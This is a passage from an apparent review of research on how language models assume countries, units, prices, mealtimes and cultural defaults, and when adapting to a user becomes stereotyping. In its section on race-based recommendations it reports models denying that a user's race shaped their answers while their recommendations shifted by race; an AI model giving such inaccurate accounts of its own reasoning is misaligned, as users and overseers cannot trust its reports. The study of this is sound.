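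The survey had only 77 responses, with as few as five for an event in one country, and the researchers treat the results as qualitative. Seventeen participants were native speakers of Tamil and seven of Hindi, so the Indian answers do not represent the whole country. The two groups may also have understood "funeral" differently, since the 13 days are for funeral rites and the Americans may have been thinking of the ceremony alone. A user who asks how much leave to take for a funeral needs to know which one the answer covers.

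Acharya and colleagues surveyed people but did not test any models. Tests of whether models know how such durations differ between countries are hard to find, and recent research on durations addresses other questions. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) uses 4,312 tweets with known locations to study how long someone will stay in a place. For example, a tweet about a departing flight implies a stay of hours, and one about visiting the Gateway Arch, a monument in St Louis, implies days. In *TComQA*, Nair, Sankar and Pal (2025) used language models to extract everyday knowledge about time from chat dialogues and news, with a precision of over 80 per cent. They note that people seldom write such knowledge down, which is another case of reporting bias.

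The evidence on greetings and time words doesn't show how long models assume events and chores take. It suggests that a model could learn from text when an Italian evening begins, but how long an Italian wedding or the weekly shop takes is a separate fact. The estimates of what an hour's wait is worth don't help either, because He and colleagues set the length of the wait.

### Daily schedules without a country

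Researchers increasingly use models to write daily schedules for imaginary people, to simulate homes, traffic or cities. If the prompt leaves out the country, the schedule may reveal which country's routines the model assumes by default. *AgentSense* (2025), which generates artificial data from household sensors, gives GPT-4o mini a person's job, age, health and personality, the day of the week and the rooms of the home. The prompt doesn't ask for a country. It includes an instruction to avoid times that fall on multiples of five or ten minutes, presumably because the schedules would otherwise be full of round numbers.

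In *MobileCity* (2025), a simulation of city life, residents' hunger falls at 8:00, 12:00 and 18:00, when they eat. Dinner at 18:00 is close to the peak dinner times in Canada and the United States and more than three hours before the peak in Spain. This is only weak evidence of a North American default, since the simulation's design may also influence when its residents eat.

Models may also have a default for what people eat. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) gives the example "For breakfast, people usually eat ___". GPT-4o, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model Qwen3-8B all answered with eggs, toast and cereal, and two of them added fruit. This is only one question in English, so it illustrates a possible default but doesn't show how common it is. Measuring a default for mealtimes would take many such questions that, unlike the mealtime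 question in BLEnD's 2026 extension, don't name a country.

### Daily schedules for six named countries

Takrouri, Cuadrado and Takáč (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation from Large Language Models for Household Energy Modeling*, did name the country when they tested five models on households in the United States, Japan, India, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil. The models first generated five types of family for each country, then gave each family member an activity and an amount of electricity for every hour of the day, with separate schedules for weekdays, weekends and seasons.

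The models produced culturally specific families when prompted to. For India, Llama 3.1 405B generated a joint family of nine, with grandparents, an uncle, an aunt and a cousin. The schedules needed several corrections. Early versions had a father helping his son with homework at the same time the son was playing video games, and put the hottest hour of an Indian summer day at ten in the morning.

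The researchers checked the results against "expected cultural norms" and compared some of the electricity figures with an existing dataset. Neither check shows whether Indian families cook or sleep at the hours in the schedule. National time-use diaries could show this for the countries that have them.

### Comparisons with real diaries

Studies that check model-written days against diaries tend to cover a single country. In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the sex, age, race, education and income of each of 4,307 people from the American Time Use Survey. The models then divided the 1,440 minutes of each person's typical day among four activities.

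In the real diaries, people averaged 247 minutes a day of work, 266 of leisure, 578 of sleep and personal care, and 349 of "other" activities. The models' answers clustered around a few round numbers of hours and barely changed with the person's race or marital status. They also gave far too little time to "other", often close to none. That category presumably includes most housework, shopping and childcare, so the models seem to have left out much of the work of running a household.

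The prompt could have caused some of this. The model had to maximise happiness, and people planning their happiest day might also leave out cleaning. It also had to describe a typical day, while each diary records one particular day. More than a quarter of the diaries contain no work, so typical days were bound to vary less than the diaries did. Qi and colleagues also estimated how traits such as marriage affect time use. But their formula, as printed, would always give the "other" category a share of zero, so the plain distributions are more reliable evidence.

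Models can come much closer to real daily routines when they have survey data. In *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026), simulated people without such data spent most of the day on biological needs and did almost no work. Their days looked much more realistic when the model had data on how similar people spend their time. *CityReal* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to simulate 3,000 residents of Tokyo for two months. The time they spent on work, commuting, housework and sleep closely matched Japan's 2021 time-use survey in each age group. The paper attributes the match to a calibration stage, so the result doesn't show that the model could reproduce Tokyo residents' routines without it.

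*Human Mobility Modeling with Household Coordination Activities under Limited Information* (2024) likewise had models retrieve relevant information before they wrote schedules. GPT-4o mini reproduced the peak times for being at home, working and dining better than the other models. The comparison data included a national travel survey from the United States, on which a model that defaults to American routines should do well anyway.

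*Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (2025) gave a model census and land-use data instead. Its diaries had mixed success against older statistical models fitted to a local travel survey. The paper leaves open whether accuracy varies from place to place and recommends checking the diaries against local travel data before using them. That check would be hardest in places with little or no such data, which the method is partly meant for.

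## Do models use what they can tell about where a user lives?

Users often reveal their country without naming it, for example by mentioning a local shop, writing a phone number in the local format or asking in a language that few people elsewhere speak. If a model still gives its default answer, it may have failed to infer the country, or it may have inferred the country but not used it. Miao and colleagues built CAPRI to distinguish these two failures.

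### Six versions of one conversation

Most CAPRI items consist of an image, a short chat about it and a final question about a measurement, such as the temperature on a thermometer. The questions cover temperature, distance, speed, room size and price. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 516 chats about 172 images, leaving gaps for two cues, and then filled the gaps for users from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The distance and room-size questions exclude the United Kingdom because people there mix metric and imperial units. This gave 4,992 conversations, each in six versions.

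| Version | What the model sees | Example for a French user |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The image and the final question | No cue |
| Neutral chat | The whole chat, with general phrases in place of the cues | No cue |
| One cue | The chat up to the first cue, then the question | The name Antoine |
| Two cues | The chat up to the second cue, then the question | Antoine and the phone number 06 12 34 56 78 |
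| Full chat | The whole chat with both cues | The same two cues |
| Stated country | The neutral chat with one sentence added | "I am from France" |

Other cues include postcodes, date formats, newspapers and mains voltages. All the conversations are in English, so the language does not point to any one of the ten countries.

Each model had to name the user's country in one task and answer the question with a number and a unit in the other. The answer counted as correct if people in the user's country use that unit. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google designed for quick everyday use, and open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families with up to 32 billion parameters. Stronger assistants may do better than these models.

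To check that the cues were clear enough, the researchers gave some full chats to people who had lived in the relevant country for at least five of the past 15 years. They chose the right unit 91 per cent of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had excluded anyone who got most answers wrong. Some participants gave room sizes in *jō* or *pyeong*, traditional Japanese and Korean units that the researchers never saw in the models' answers.

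### Models infer the country but often choose the wrong unit

Without cues, the models almost never named the right country. One cue raised their accuracy to about 80 per cent, and two made it nearly perfect. They chose the right unit 30 to 60 per cent of the time without cues, but this improved much more slowly and was still less accurate than their naming of the country when the chat contained both cues. The models mostly recognised the cues, since they could name the country when the prompt asked for it, but they often did not use it to answer a question about a thermometer or a chair.

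This lag appeared even though the prompt included an instruction to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. Ordinary users don't add such an instruction, so the lag may be larger in everyday chats.

The two scores are not directly comparable, though. A program that ignored the chat and always answered in metric units, with prices in US dollars, would choose the right unit in 74 per cent of the 3,672 measurement conversations, because most of the ten countries use the metric system. A program that always named the same country would be right about a tenth of the time. A model can therefore get a fairly high unit score without using any cue, so the improvement from one version to the next is more informative than the score. Prices are the hardest to get right by chance, because each country has its own currency.

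Some cues to a user's country also show which units the user uses. In a chat about two cats on a patio, the user says it feels like 25 °C (75 °F in the American version) before asking how far apart the cats are. A model could answer in metres because the user has just used a metric unit, without inferring the user's country.

When the user stated the country, the gap between the two tasks narrowed for every model family except Llama. The Llama model always named the country correctly but still often chose the wrong unit, possibly because it lacked information about which units people use in each country.

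### Inferring the country first

Miao and colleagues found that models chose units better when they reasoned before answering, and better still when the prompt also told them to infer the user's background first. The best model of each family that could reason was then at least as good at choosing the unit as at inferring the country. With Gemini, the gap between the two was already very small after one cue. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models kept a clear gap even when told to infer the user's background.

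A likely reason is that once a model has written that the user is from France, it answers the question much as it would if the user had said so.

The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. The researchers counted how often it used a word such as "so" or "since" to connect the inferred country to the choice of unit. With guidance, this happened in 3 per cent of cases for the smallest Gemma model, 37 per cent for the next largest and 93 per cent for the largest. For Qwen, it rose from 71 per cent in the smaller model to 97 per cent in the larger one. These counts are probably too low, because the search looked for set phrases and missed implied connections. The researchers read ten texts in which the search had found a country but no connection, and nine of them implied one.

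Guided reasoning may still leave large errors that CAPRI wouldn't detect, because it scores only the unit, not the magnitude. The prompt required a number even when the model was unsure, and any number was accepted. If a French user asks what a kitchen chair costs, "4,000 euros" counts as correct, and so does an American price with a euro sign in place of the dollar sign. In the experiments by Bui and colleagues, reasoning helped large models convert units but did not improve their estimates of local prices, and the same may well be true of guided reasoning on CAPRI.

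### Why the defaults don't fit one country

When the models saw only the image and the question, they most often declined to name a country, and the country they named most often was the United States. The smaller Qwen model refused to guess, while the larger one named the United States 94 per cent of the time. Llama and Gemini varied their guesses more, with noticeable shares for Japan, the United Kingdom and India. The models mostly gave prices in dollars, and Gemini always did, but they mostly gave measurements in metric units, which few Americans would expect.

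No single country fits all of these defaults. Ecuador, which uses the metric system and the US dollar, would fit the units and prices but not the guesses of the United States.

A single set of weights over countries could nevertheless produce the whole pattern. Suppose a model gives the United States a weight of 0.3 and gives 0.1 to each of seven other metric countries, each with its own currency. The United States is then the most likely country, and the dollar is the most likely currency because no other currency has a weight above 0.1. But Celsius is the most likely temperature scale, because the seven metric countries add up to 0.7. Miao and colleagues used greedy decoding, so a model with these weights would name the United States, read the thermometer in Celsius and price the chair in dollars, without assuming any one country throughout.

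This would also explain why Qwen preferred metric units even though it named the United States 94 per cent of the time, since the country could have had much less than 94 per cent of the weight in each reply.

The experiment cannot show that the models work this way. They may have learned a usual unit for each kind of question, with no country involved. Word frequency could explain the answers in dollars, since a search of a large body of web text found 113 million mentions of "USD", about twice as many as for all the other currencies in the study combined. It explains the speed answers less well, since about 70 per cent of the speed units in the text were imperial. The probabilities that a model gives to each country, unit and currency would help decide between the two explanations, because they contain more information than the single most likely reply.

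A metric default suits nearly all users outside the United States, but a dollar default suits very few of them.

### Do cues change what "evening" means?

The remaining 1,320 conversations ask for the time on a clock or the quantity of something in a picture. The model has to choose one of five time words, from "morning" to "night", or one of five quantity words: "few", "some", "half", "most" or "almost all". The researchers set no right answers for these vague words. Instead they measured how much a model's answers differed between countries:

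**divergence = the average, over all 45 pairs of countries, of the share of conversations in which the two countries' answers differ**

A model's answers would diverge if, for example, it called 6 pm "afternoon" for a Brazilian user and "evening" for a French one. Divergence generally rose as the chats contained more cues about where the user lives, and guided reasoning raised it further. For some models, it fell again when the user stated the country.

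A higher divergence shows that the cues change the answers, but not that the answers move towards local usage. Gemini's answers for ten clocks showing times from 11 am to 8 pm suggest that they often don't. The first cue changed one answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, and the second moved the boundary between noon and afternoon for seven. The changes went in the same direction regardless of the country, so perhaps any extra detail in the chat would have had the same effect.

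Miao and colleagues also looked for the country closest to each model's default by comparing its answers for each country with those for the neutral chat. They reasoned that cues from the closest country should rarely change the answer. When the user stated the country, the larger Qwen model changed its answer in 1.5 per cent of the Chinese conversations and 3.8 per cent of the American ones. The researchers connect this to Qwen's Chinese developer.

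That is too much to conclude from so few cases. With 132 conversations per country, the difference is two changed answers versus five, and each percentage has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. Israel's figure was as low as China's, and a low figure could also mean that the model ignored the cue. The rankings are also unstable. Gemini changed its answers less often for Brazil than for any other country when the user stated the country (6.1 per cent), but more often for Brazil than for any other when the chat only hinted at it (10.6 per cent).

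Shwartz's survey of when people say evening and night begin provides a partial human standard, covering three of CAPRI's countries (the United States, India and Brazil). Comparing the models' answers with the survey would show whether the cues at least shift the answers in the right direction.

### When the language is the cue

Many users hint at where they live by writing in their own language, a cue that CAPRI's English conversations leave out. In a small follow-up, Miao and colleagues translated the 63 chats about prices into Korean, French and Brazilian Portuguese. The larger Qwen model then easily named South Korea, France or Brazil, even from the question alone. It was again less reliable at using the country than at recognising it, giving the price in US dollars in 29 per cent of cases with the question alone and in 5 per cent with the full chat.

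*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference between naming a country and implying it. When asked questions in languages other than English, models often gave answers that suited the English-speaking world. Their answers became much more local when the prompt included the cultural context. The models therefore had local knowledge that they often did not use when the language was the only cue.

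The researchers then tried to bring it out by steering. Like Han and colleagues, they gave the model prompts without the cultural context and added the effect of that context to its internal activity. This also made the answers more local, and a similar change worked across the non-English languages they studied.

If much the same steering change makes answers in different languages suit different countries, the change itself can hardly specify a country. Probably the language indicates the country and the steering makes the model use that information. This would match CAPRI's finding that models can often infer a country without using it.

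Steering does not always recover much, and the gain in Han and colleagues' experiment was small. It also requires access to the inside of the model, so a developer could use it but an ordinary chatbot user could not.

### A Turkish speaker in Berlin

Language is a misleading cue for people who live abroad. A chatbot may also have the user's internet address, which roughly shows where the connection is. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, varied the two separately. On 29 and 30 August 2026, he asked ChatGPT, without logging in, to recommend accounting software for freelancers, using connections in Berlin, Oslo, Istanbul and Tallinn. He asked six times for each combination of place and language.

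| Connection | Language of the question | Replies naming the most frequent local product | Replies naming a global product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | German | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Berlin | Turkish | 5 of 6 | Not reported |
| Berlin | English | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Oslo | Norwegian | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Oslo | English | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Istanbul | Turkish | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Istanbul | English | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
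| Tallinn | Estonian | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Tallinn | Russian | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Tallinn | English | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

When asked in Turkish from Berlin, the interface answered in Turkish about German products, with an opening that meant "if you work as a freelancer in Germany". Each of the main Turkish products appeared in only one of the six replies. Answers to questions in Russian from Tallinn likewise mentioned Estonian products and never Russian ones. In both cases, the location determined which country's products appeared, and the language affected how local the answer was.

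This is better for migrants than choosing a country by language alone, as models tended to do in Wang and Suresh's audit, where the prompts included no location.

Questions in English got far fewer recommendations for local products. In two of the six English replies from Tallinn, a widely used chatbot said that the user was in Estonia and that the country's rules on VAT and electronic invoices favoured a locally focused system, but it then recommended five global products and no Estonian one. This is the same kind of mistake the models in CAPRI made, because the chatbot did not apply what it had said about the user's country to its recommendation.

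The effect of language did not extend to project-management software. ChatGPT named no local product in any language, although Germany has several. Żatuchin suggests that ChatGPT adapts more when national law affects the choice, as it does for accounting, but he did not test a third category, so this remains a guess. ChatGPT might also have found different web pages for questions in different languages. He could not check this because these replies showed no citations.

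Six replies is a small sample, especially since ChatGPT's top recommendation often changed when the same question was repeated. A product that appears in a fifth of all replies would be missing from all six about a quarter of the time. Żatuchin also runs a company that sells measurements of how visible businesses are in AI answers, and the study supports measuring in several languages. The sharpest contrasts, such as six out of six against none, are unlikely to be due to chance, but they come from one question to one chatbot.

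The study measured which products ChatGPT named, not how it estimated everyday quantities. A Turkish speaker in Berlin who asks what a flat costs to rent probably wants Berlin rents in euros. The results give some reason to expect a model to answer that way, though its figure could still be wrong.

Many tests of models' defaults may miss some of the adaptation that real users get, because they send questions through an API, a connection for software developers that does not give the model the user's location. When Żatuchin asked in English through the API, he got an American answer, while the ChatGPT website sometimes named local products in Berlin and Oslo.

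### Asking in a language or asking for a perspective

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) found language to be a much weaker cue than an explicit instruction to answer from a country's perspective, although language appeared powerful in the ChatGPT experiment. The researchers gave ten models 63 questions from two international surveys of values, the Hofstede Values Survey Module and the World Values Survey. The questions are about matters such as the importance of religion or leisure, not quantities. The prompts covered 11 countries and their main languages, and the researchers compared the models' replies with those of people in each country.

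The table shows average correlations across countries. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's answers vary between countries exactly in line with people's answers, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Prompt | Hofstede survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, with the country's perspective | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, with the country's perspective | 0.53 | 0.44 |

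Changing the language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a perspective did, but the changes had little to do with how people in those countries differ. CAPRI's time words had the same problem. Naming the perspective while using the local language also worked less well than naming it in English.

Even asking the models to answer as someone from a particular country did not remove their default. When they answered in English as a Brazilian, their overall pattern of answers correlated at 0.40 with that of real Brazilians and at 0.76 with that of Germans. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that the models' answers leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan whatever the prompt.

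Language may be a weaker cue for values than for conventions because of reporting bias. Korean web pages often mention Korea's currency or emergency number, but few state how important leisure is to the average Korean. Habits such as mealtimes probably lie in between. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

Another reason not to apply these results directly to everyday questions is that the prompts told the model to reply as a person from the country, whereas a user who mentions living in Brazil is not asking the model to pretend to be Brazilian. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested this difference on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model, with 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. Some prompts gave the user's country, some told the model to play a person from that country, and some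 asked it to predict how people there would answer.

Prediction prompts brought the answers closest to those of real people for three of the four models. Role-play and stating the user's country had weaker or less stable effects. The study did not test everyday quantities, but if the same holds for them, a model would give a more local answer to "When do people in Spain eat dinner?" than to "I live in Spain. When should I serve dinner?"

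## When does adapting to a user's country become stereotyping?

Suppose a user who lives in Spain asks a model to help plan a dinner party. The model could give the oven temperature in Celsius, the standard unit there. It could mention that weekday dinners in Spain peak at about 21:25. Or it could write the invitations for 21:30 without comment, which assumes that this user dines when most Spaniards do.

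Stereotyping means treating a generalisation about a group as a fact about one of its members. A model can therefore stereotype a person even when the average it relies on is accurate.

Giving the temperature in Celsius raises few problems. Nearly every oven in Spain uses it, and a reader who prefers Fahrenheit will notice the mismatch and can convert the number. A typical figure is riskier because it can be wrong, as when GPT-4 answered most BLEnD questions about Ethiopian food with injera, and because it hides how much people differ. But it describes Spain, and users can compare it with their own plans. When the model sets the invitation for 21:30, it makes a claim about the user, who may not notice.

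Typical figures and presumptions also differ in accuracy. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asking GPT-5.4 to predict what someone in a country would answer brought its answers 0.073 closer to those of people there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling it that the user was from that country brought them only 0.007 closer, although they still changed a good deal. A model can therefore change its answers because of a user's country without matching people there much better. The small gain is not necessarily a fault, because a model need not share its user's values.

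### How much does a country reveal about one person?

Whether adapting to a user's country becomes stereotyping depends on how much the averages of two countries differ compared with how much people differ within each country. Suppose that average dinner times in two countries are two hours apart, and that individual dinner times in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one hour. About two-thirds of people then dine within an hour of their country's average.

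Now pick one person at random from each country. The difference between their dinner times averages two hours, and its standard deviation is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 hours. The person from the later country dines first if the difference falls below zero, so the probability is:

**P(person from the later country dines first) = Φ(−gap ÷ 1.41)**

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For a gap of two hours, the result is about 8 per cent. The table also covers other gaps and gives the share of people who eat dinner closer to the other country's average time than to their own country's.

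| Gap between the averages | Person from the later country dines first | Other country's average is closer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 43% | 45% |
| 1 hour | 24% | 31% |
| 2 hours | 8% | 16% |
| 3 hours | 2% | 7% |

When the two countries' averages differ by two hours, switching from the other country's average to the local one improves the answer for 84 per cent of people and worsens it for 16 per cent. When they differ by 15 minutes, the switch improves the answer for only 55 per cent and worsens it for 45 per cent.

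Real gaps between countries cover this range. In Martín-Olalla's time-use data, dinner peaks ten minutes apart in France and Italy, but two hours and 45 minutes apart in the United States and Spain. If individuals vary as much as they do in the example, a model has good reason to distinguish Spaniards from Americans but almost no reason to distinguish Italians from the French.

Even a large gap between two countries' averages does not justify assuming that a particular person is close to their own country's average. In the example, about a third of people dine more than an hour before or after their country's average, however far apart the two averages are.

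### Five regions of India

These calculations treat a country as a single group. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, tested that assumption for India, which has 28 states, eight union territories and 22 official languages. Their benchmark, INDICA, began with 611 questions about everyday life, on topics such as food, education, money, festivals and traffic. Five people from each of five regions (North, South, East, West and Central) answered every question. A region counted as agreeing on a question if at least four of its five people gave equivalent answers. The researchers kept the 515 questions on which at least one region agreed, which gave them 1,630 regional answers.

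For 132 of the questions, people within each of the five regions agreed on an answer, but the answer was the same in all five regions for only 52 of them (39.4 per cent). For example, all five regions agreed that cars may not have tinted windows. But when asked when shops most often offer discounts, people in the North, West and Centre named the festival of Diwali, people in the East named Durga Puja, and people in the South named both Diwali and Pongal.

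The 39.4 per cent probably understates how much the regions share, because the researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. Any two regions agreed on 60 to 68 per cent of the questions for which both had an answer. A regional answer can also hide differences within the region. Across the original 611 questions, four out of five people from the same region agreed only 53 per cent of the time. Five people are a very small sample of a region, and these were online workers, probably more urban and more fluent in English than most Indians.

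Madhusudan and colleagues then put the questions to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and named the region in each. Depending on the model, only 13.4 to 20.9 per cent of the answers were fully correct, but another 61 to 75 per cent were partly correct. Of 100 partly correct answers from Claude that the researchers examined, 89 had simply added too much. With half marks for partly correct answers, every model scored between 49.5 and 52.6 per cent. The models seem to know the general custom but add details that people in the region did not mention.

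The researchers tested the models' defaults with 79 multiple-choice questions that named no region and offered at least three different regional answers. An even spread would give each region about 20 per cent of the choices. The models chose Central India's answer 24.7 to 28.8 per cent of the time and North India's 22.4 to 26.1 per cent, but West and East India's only 13 to 19 per cent each. A model that correctly infers that a user is in India may therefore still favour one part of the country, much as models that answer in Spanish favour Spain and Mexico over Honduras.

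The even spread is a questionable baseline because the regions have unequal populations. A model that always picked the most widespread answer would also tend to favour North and Central India, because those two agree with each other more often than any other pair of regions. The researchers' explanation is that Hindi, the main language of both regions, has 10 to 100 times as much online text as languages such as Assamese and Kannada. They also cite Bollywood, but that explanation fits less well because the industry is based in Mumbai, in the west.

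INDICA contains few everyday quantities. It leaves out the category of living standards and routines, so it can't show how much dinner times or household budgets vary within India.

### Income, cities and migration

INDICA did not separate rich from poor or city from countryside, and comparable tests that do are hard to find. How much these differences matter should depend on the quantity. Rich and poor customers pay about the same for a litre of milk in the same shop, but their weekly food bills may be very different. Rents depend heavily on where tenants live. If half of a country's tenants pay €1,200 in cities and the other half pay €500 in the countryside, the national average is €850, which none of them pays. Someone whose nearest supermarket is 30 kilometres away will also have a different idea of "far" from someone who lives above one.

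Migrants may need estimates based on different countries for different questions. Someone who has moved from Manila to Madrid pays Madrid rent in euros but may still eat dinner at the hour that was usual in Manila. A model needs this person's current location to estimate their rent, and it cannot get that from a Filipino name, even if it correctly infers where the family came from.

### What models infer from a name

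But names are among the most common cues a chatbot has. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis which found that ChatGPT's memory feature had stored users' names more often than anything else.

The researchers tested 900 popular first names, 30 from each of 30 countries. Each prompt began with "My name is" and the name, followed by a question about food, clothing or traditions that did not mention a country. Another model judged whether the reply presumed a particular culture, based mainly on the reply's first suggestion. Its verdicts matched human judgements 91 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran the questions without a name and subtracted the rate at which each culture appeared in those replies.

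Including a name raised the share of replies that presumed the matching culture from 0.1 to 5 per cent for clothing and from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent for traditions. The rates were between 20 and 35 per cent for Japanese, Korean, Indian and American names, but for Canadian and Swedish names some models suggested things from the matching country less often than when given no name.

Many names belong to several countries, and the models tended to link these to the largest or best-documented one. "James" led to American suggestions in about 12 per cent of replies and Canadian ones in 0.6 per cent. When the researchers asked the models to list the countries a name might come from and then choose one, the models listed Canada but chose another country for 92.5 per cent of Canadian names. The figure was 55 per cent for Brazilian and British names and 20 per cent for Italian ones. One would expect this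 pattern from a model that always picks the most probable country, because it would treat every Canadian called James as American if the name was more likely to be American than Canadian.

CAPRI, the benchmark that tested whether models use cues, counts a model as successful if it infers from the name Antoine and a French phone number that a user wants prices in euros. Pawar and colleagues, by contrast, treat an inference from a name as a presumption that could misrepresent the user. The two views are easier to reconcile in light of what the model uses the inference for. Everyone in France uses the same currency, and a phone number is some evidence of where a person lives. A model can be much less certain about what someone called Antoine likes to eat.

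### Recommendations that change with the user's race

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) compared cues that users give deliberately with those they give by accident. They generated about 120,000 requests for recommendations of American universities or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, and sent them to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some requests stated the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". Others hinted at it through dialect or a detail associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The rest gave no sign of the user's race.

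The researchers looked up what share of the residents or students in each recommended place belonged to the user's racial group. Stated race had the largest effect, associated interests had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had very little. The researchers then asked each model whether race had influenced its recommendations. The table shows the average percentage of residents who shared the user's race in the neighbourhoods Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended.

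| User | No cue about race | Cue given, model denied using it | Cue given, model acknowledged using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12.5 | 17.1 | 36.5 |
| Hispanic | 32.6 | 38.7 | 47.2 |
| Asian | 9.9 | 12.9 | 17.5 |
| White | 42.6 | 42.4 | 50.0 |

Recommendations for the three non-White groups shifted even when the model denied using race. When race was only implied, models acknowledged using it in at most 7.7 per cent of cases, so users can't rely on asking the model whether race affected its recommendations.

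Even users who wanted their race taken into account could get a narrow picture of their group. When users said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods that were home to only 7.8 per cent of the three cities' Black residents, compared with more than half for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Both studies are about preferences, so they are indirect evidence about how models estimate everyday quantities. They suggest that a name or an interest could also affect an estimated rent or mealtime, but neither study tested this.

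### Does the model really identify the user's group?

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested whether models infer a user's identity from stereotypical cues. The study used 14,000 conversations with a simulated user. In about three-quarters of them, the user mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a particular group, and the rest were neutral. The researchers then used a probe, a small program trained to detect from a model's internal activity which group it has associated with the user. For Google's Gemma, the probe indicated "Asian" after 98.8 per cent of conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4 per cent of neutral ones. Some of these inferences persisted even when the user had stated a different identity. For Llama, the probe indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of those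 conversations.

Real conversations contain far fewer stereotypes. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, placed questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics after thousands of real chats whose users had given their age, ethnicity, region and other details. The models' answers differed only slightly between groups. Significant differences in recommended salary averaged $360 a year between the most distinct groups, and those on yes-or-no questions came to at most 2.5 answers out of 50. But recommended salaries differed by as much as $20,000 between individual chats.

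The topic of the chat explained these differences better than who the user was. Chats about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and chats about tight budgets or job searches led to lower ones. This is still unfair, since a person's holiday plans have no bearing on what a job should pay. But a model can make this error without identifying the person's group.

A model's advice also depends on the kind of cue that signals who the user is. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used 14.8 million prompts to measure how a model's advice changed when names, dialect, past chats or explicit statements signalled a user's race or gender in the United States. The changes for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled both races, but changes for users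 of the same race correlated at only about 0.66 when the kinds of cue differed. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found more agreement between cues but warn that the choice of cue can change a study's conclusions about bias.

The same thing happens with a country in one CAPRI conversation about a basket of eggs. In Miao and colleagues' results, Gemini described the quantity of eggs as "some" when it had no cue about the user. The name Lucas and a mention of samba changed this to "half", but "I am from Brazil" left it at "some". If the model were applying a belief about how Brazilians use these words, the explicit statement should have had at least as much effect.

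### When the average is the best guess

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tried to measure directly whether models replace individuals with their groups. They gave seven models profiles of 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, with details such as age, education, occupation and continent, and had the models predict each person's answers to 55 of the survey's questions. For 80.8 per cent of people, averaged over six ways of grouping them, GPT-5.1's predictions were closer to the centre of the person's group than the person's own answers were. The answers of another random member of the group would be closer about 50 per cent of the time.

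A sensible guess would also produce the higher figure, which Zhong and colleagues interpret as stereotyping. In the dinner example, a model given only a user's country would make the smallest average error by always answering with that country's average. Its answers would then be closer to the centre than almost every real person's, and it would score about 100 per cent on this measure. The model would be wrong to present the guess as a fact about the user, or to keep to it after the user had provided better information.

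The researchers also replaced the profiles with chats about careers or investments, which another model had written to suit each person. GPT-5.1's figure fell from 80.8 to 32.4 per cent. They see this as a partial return of individuality, and in a smaller test with 80 real chats, three of four models similarly moved away from the group's centre. But GPT-5.1's answers also became less accurate. Their average correlation with the person's real answers was 0.61 with a profile, 0.58 with no information, and 0.54 to 0.57 with a chat.

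### The case for adapting

A model that ignores every cue about where a user lives falls back on its default, which was usually American in Wang and Suresh's audit of legal questions in English. Ignoring those cues to avoid stereotyping would therefore give American answers to many people who live elsewhere.

Kantharuban and colleagues make the same argument about race. Removing every cue eliminated racial stereotypes from the recommendations, but the resulting recommendations were close to those White users already got. Mentioning their race made little difference for White users, while other users had to reveal more about themselves to get tailored answers. A Honduran is in a similar position if they have to name Honduras to get a local price but an American doesn't have to name the United States.

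However, their measure treats a recommendation as better suited to Black users if more Black people live in the neighbourhood. This assumes that people want neighbours of their own race, which is true of only some people. Everyday quantities often avoid this problem, because an estimate of the local price of milk is right or wrong whatever the customer prefers.

The argument is right that ignoring cues is not neutral, but it does not justify guessing a user's ethnicity or habits, because a model can give Spanish dinner times to someone in Spain without assuming when that person eats. People may also disagree about how much adaptation they want. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) notes that what counts as helpful or intrusive may differ between languages and cultures.

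### Which argument holds for which quantity?

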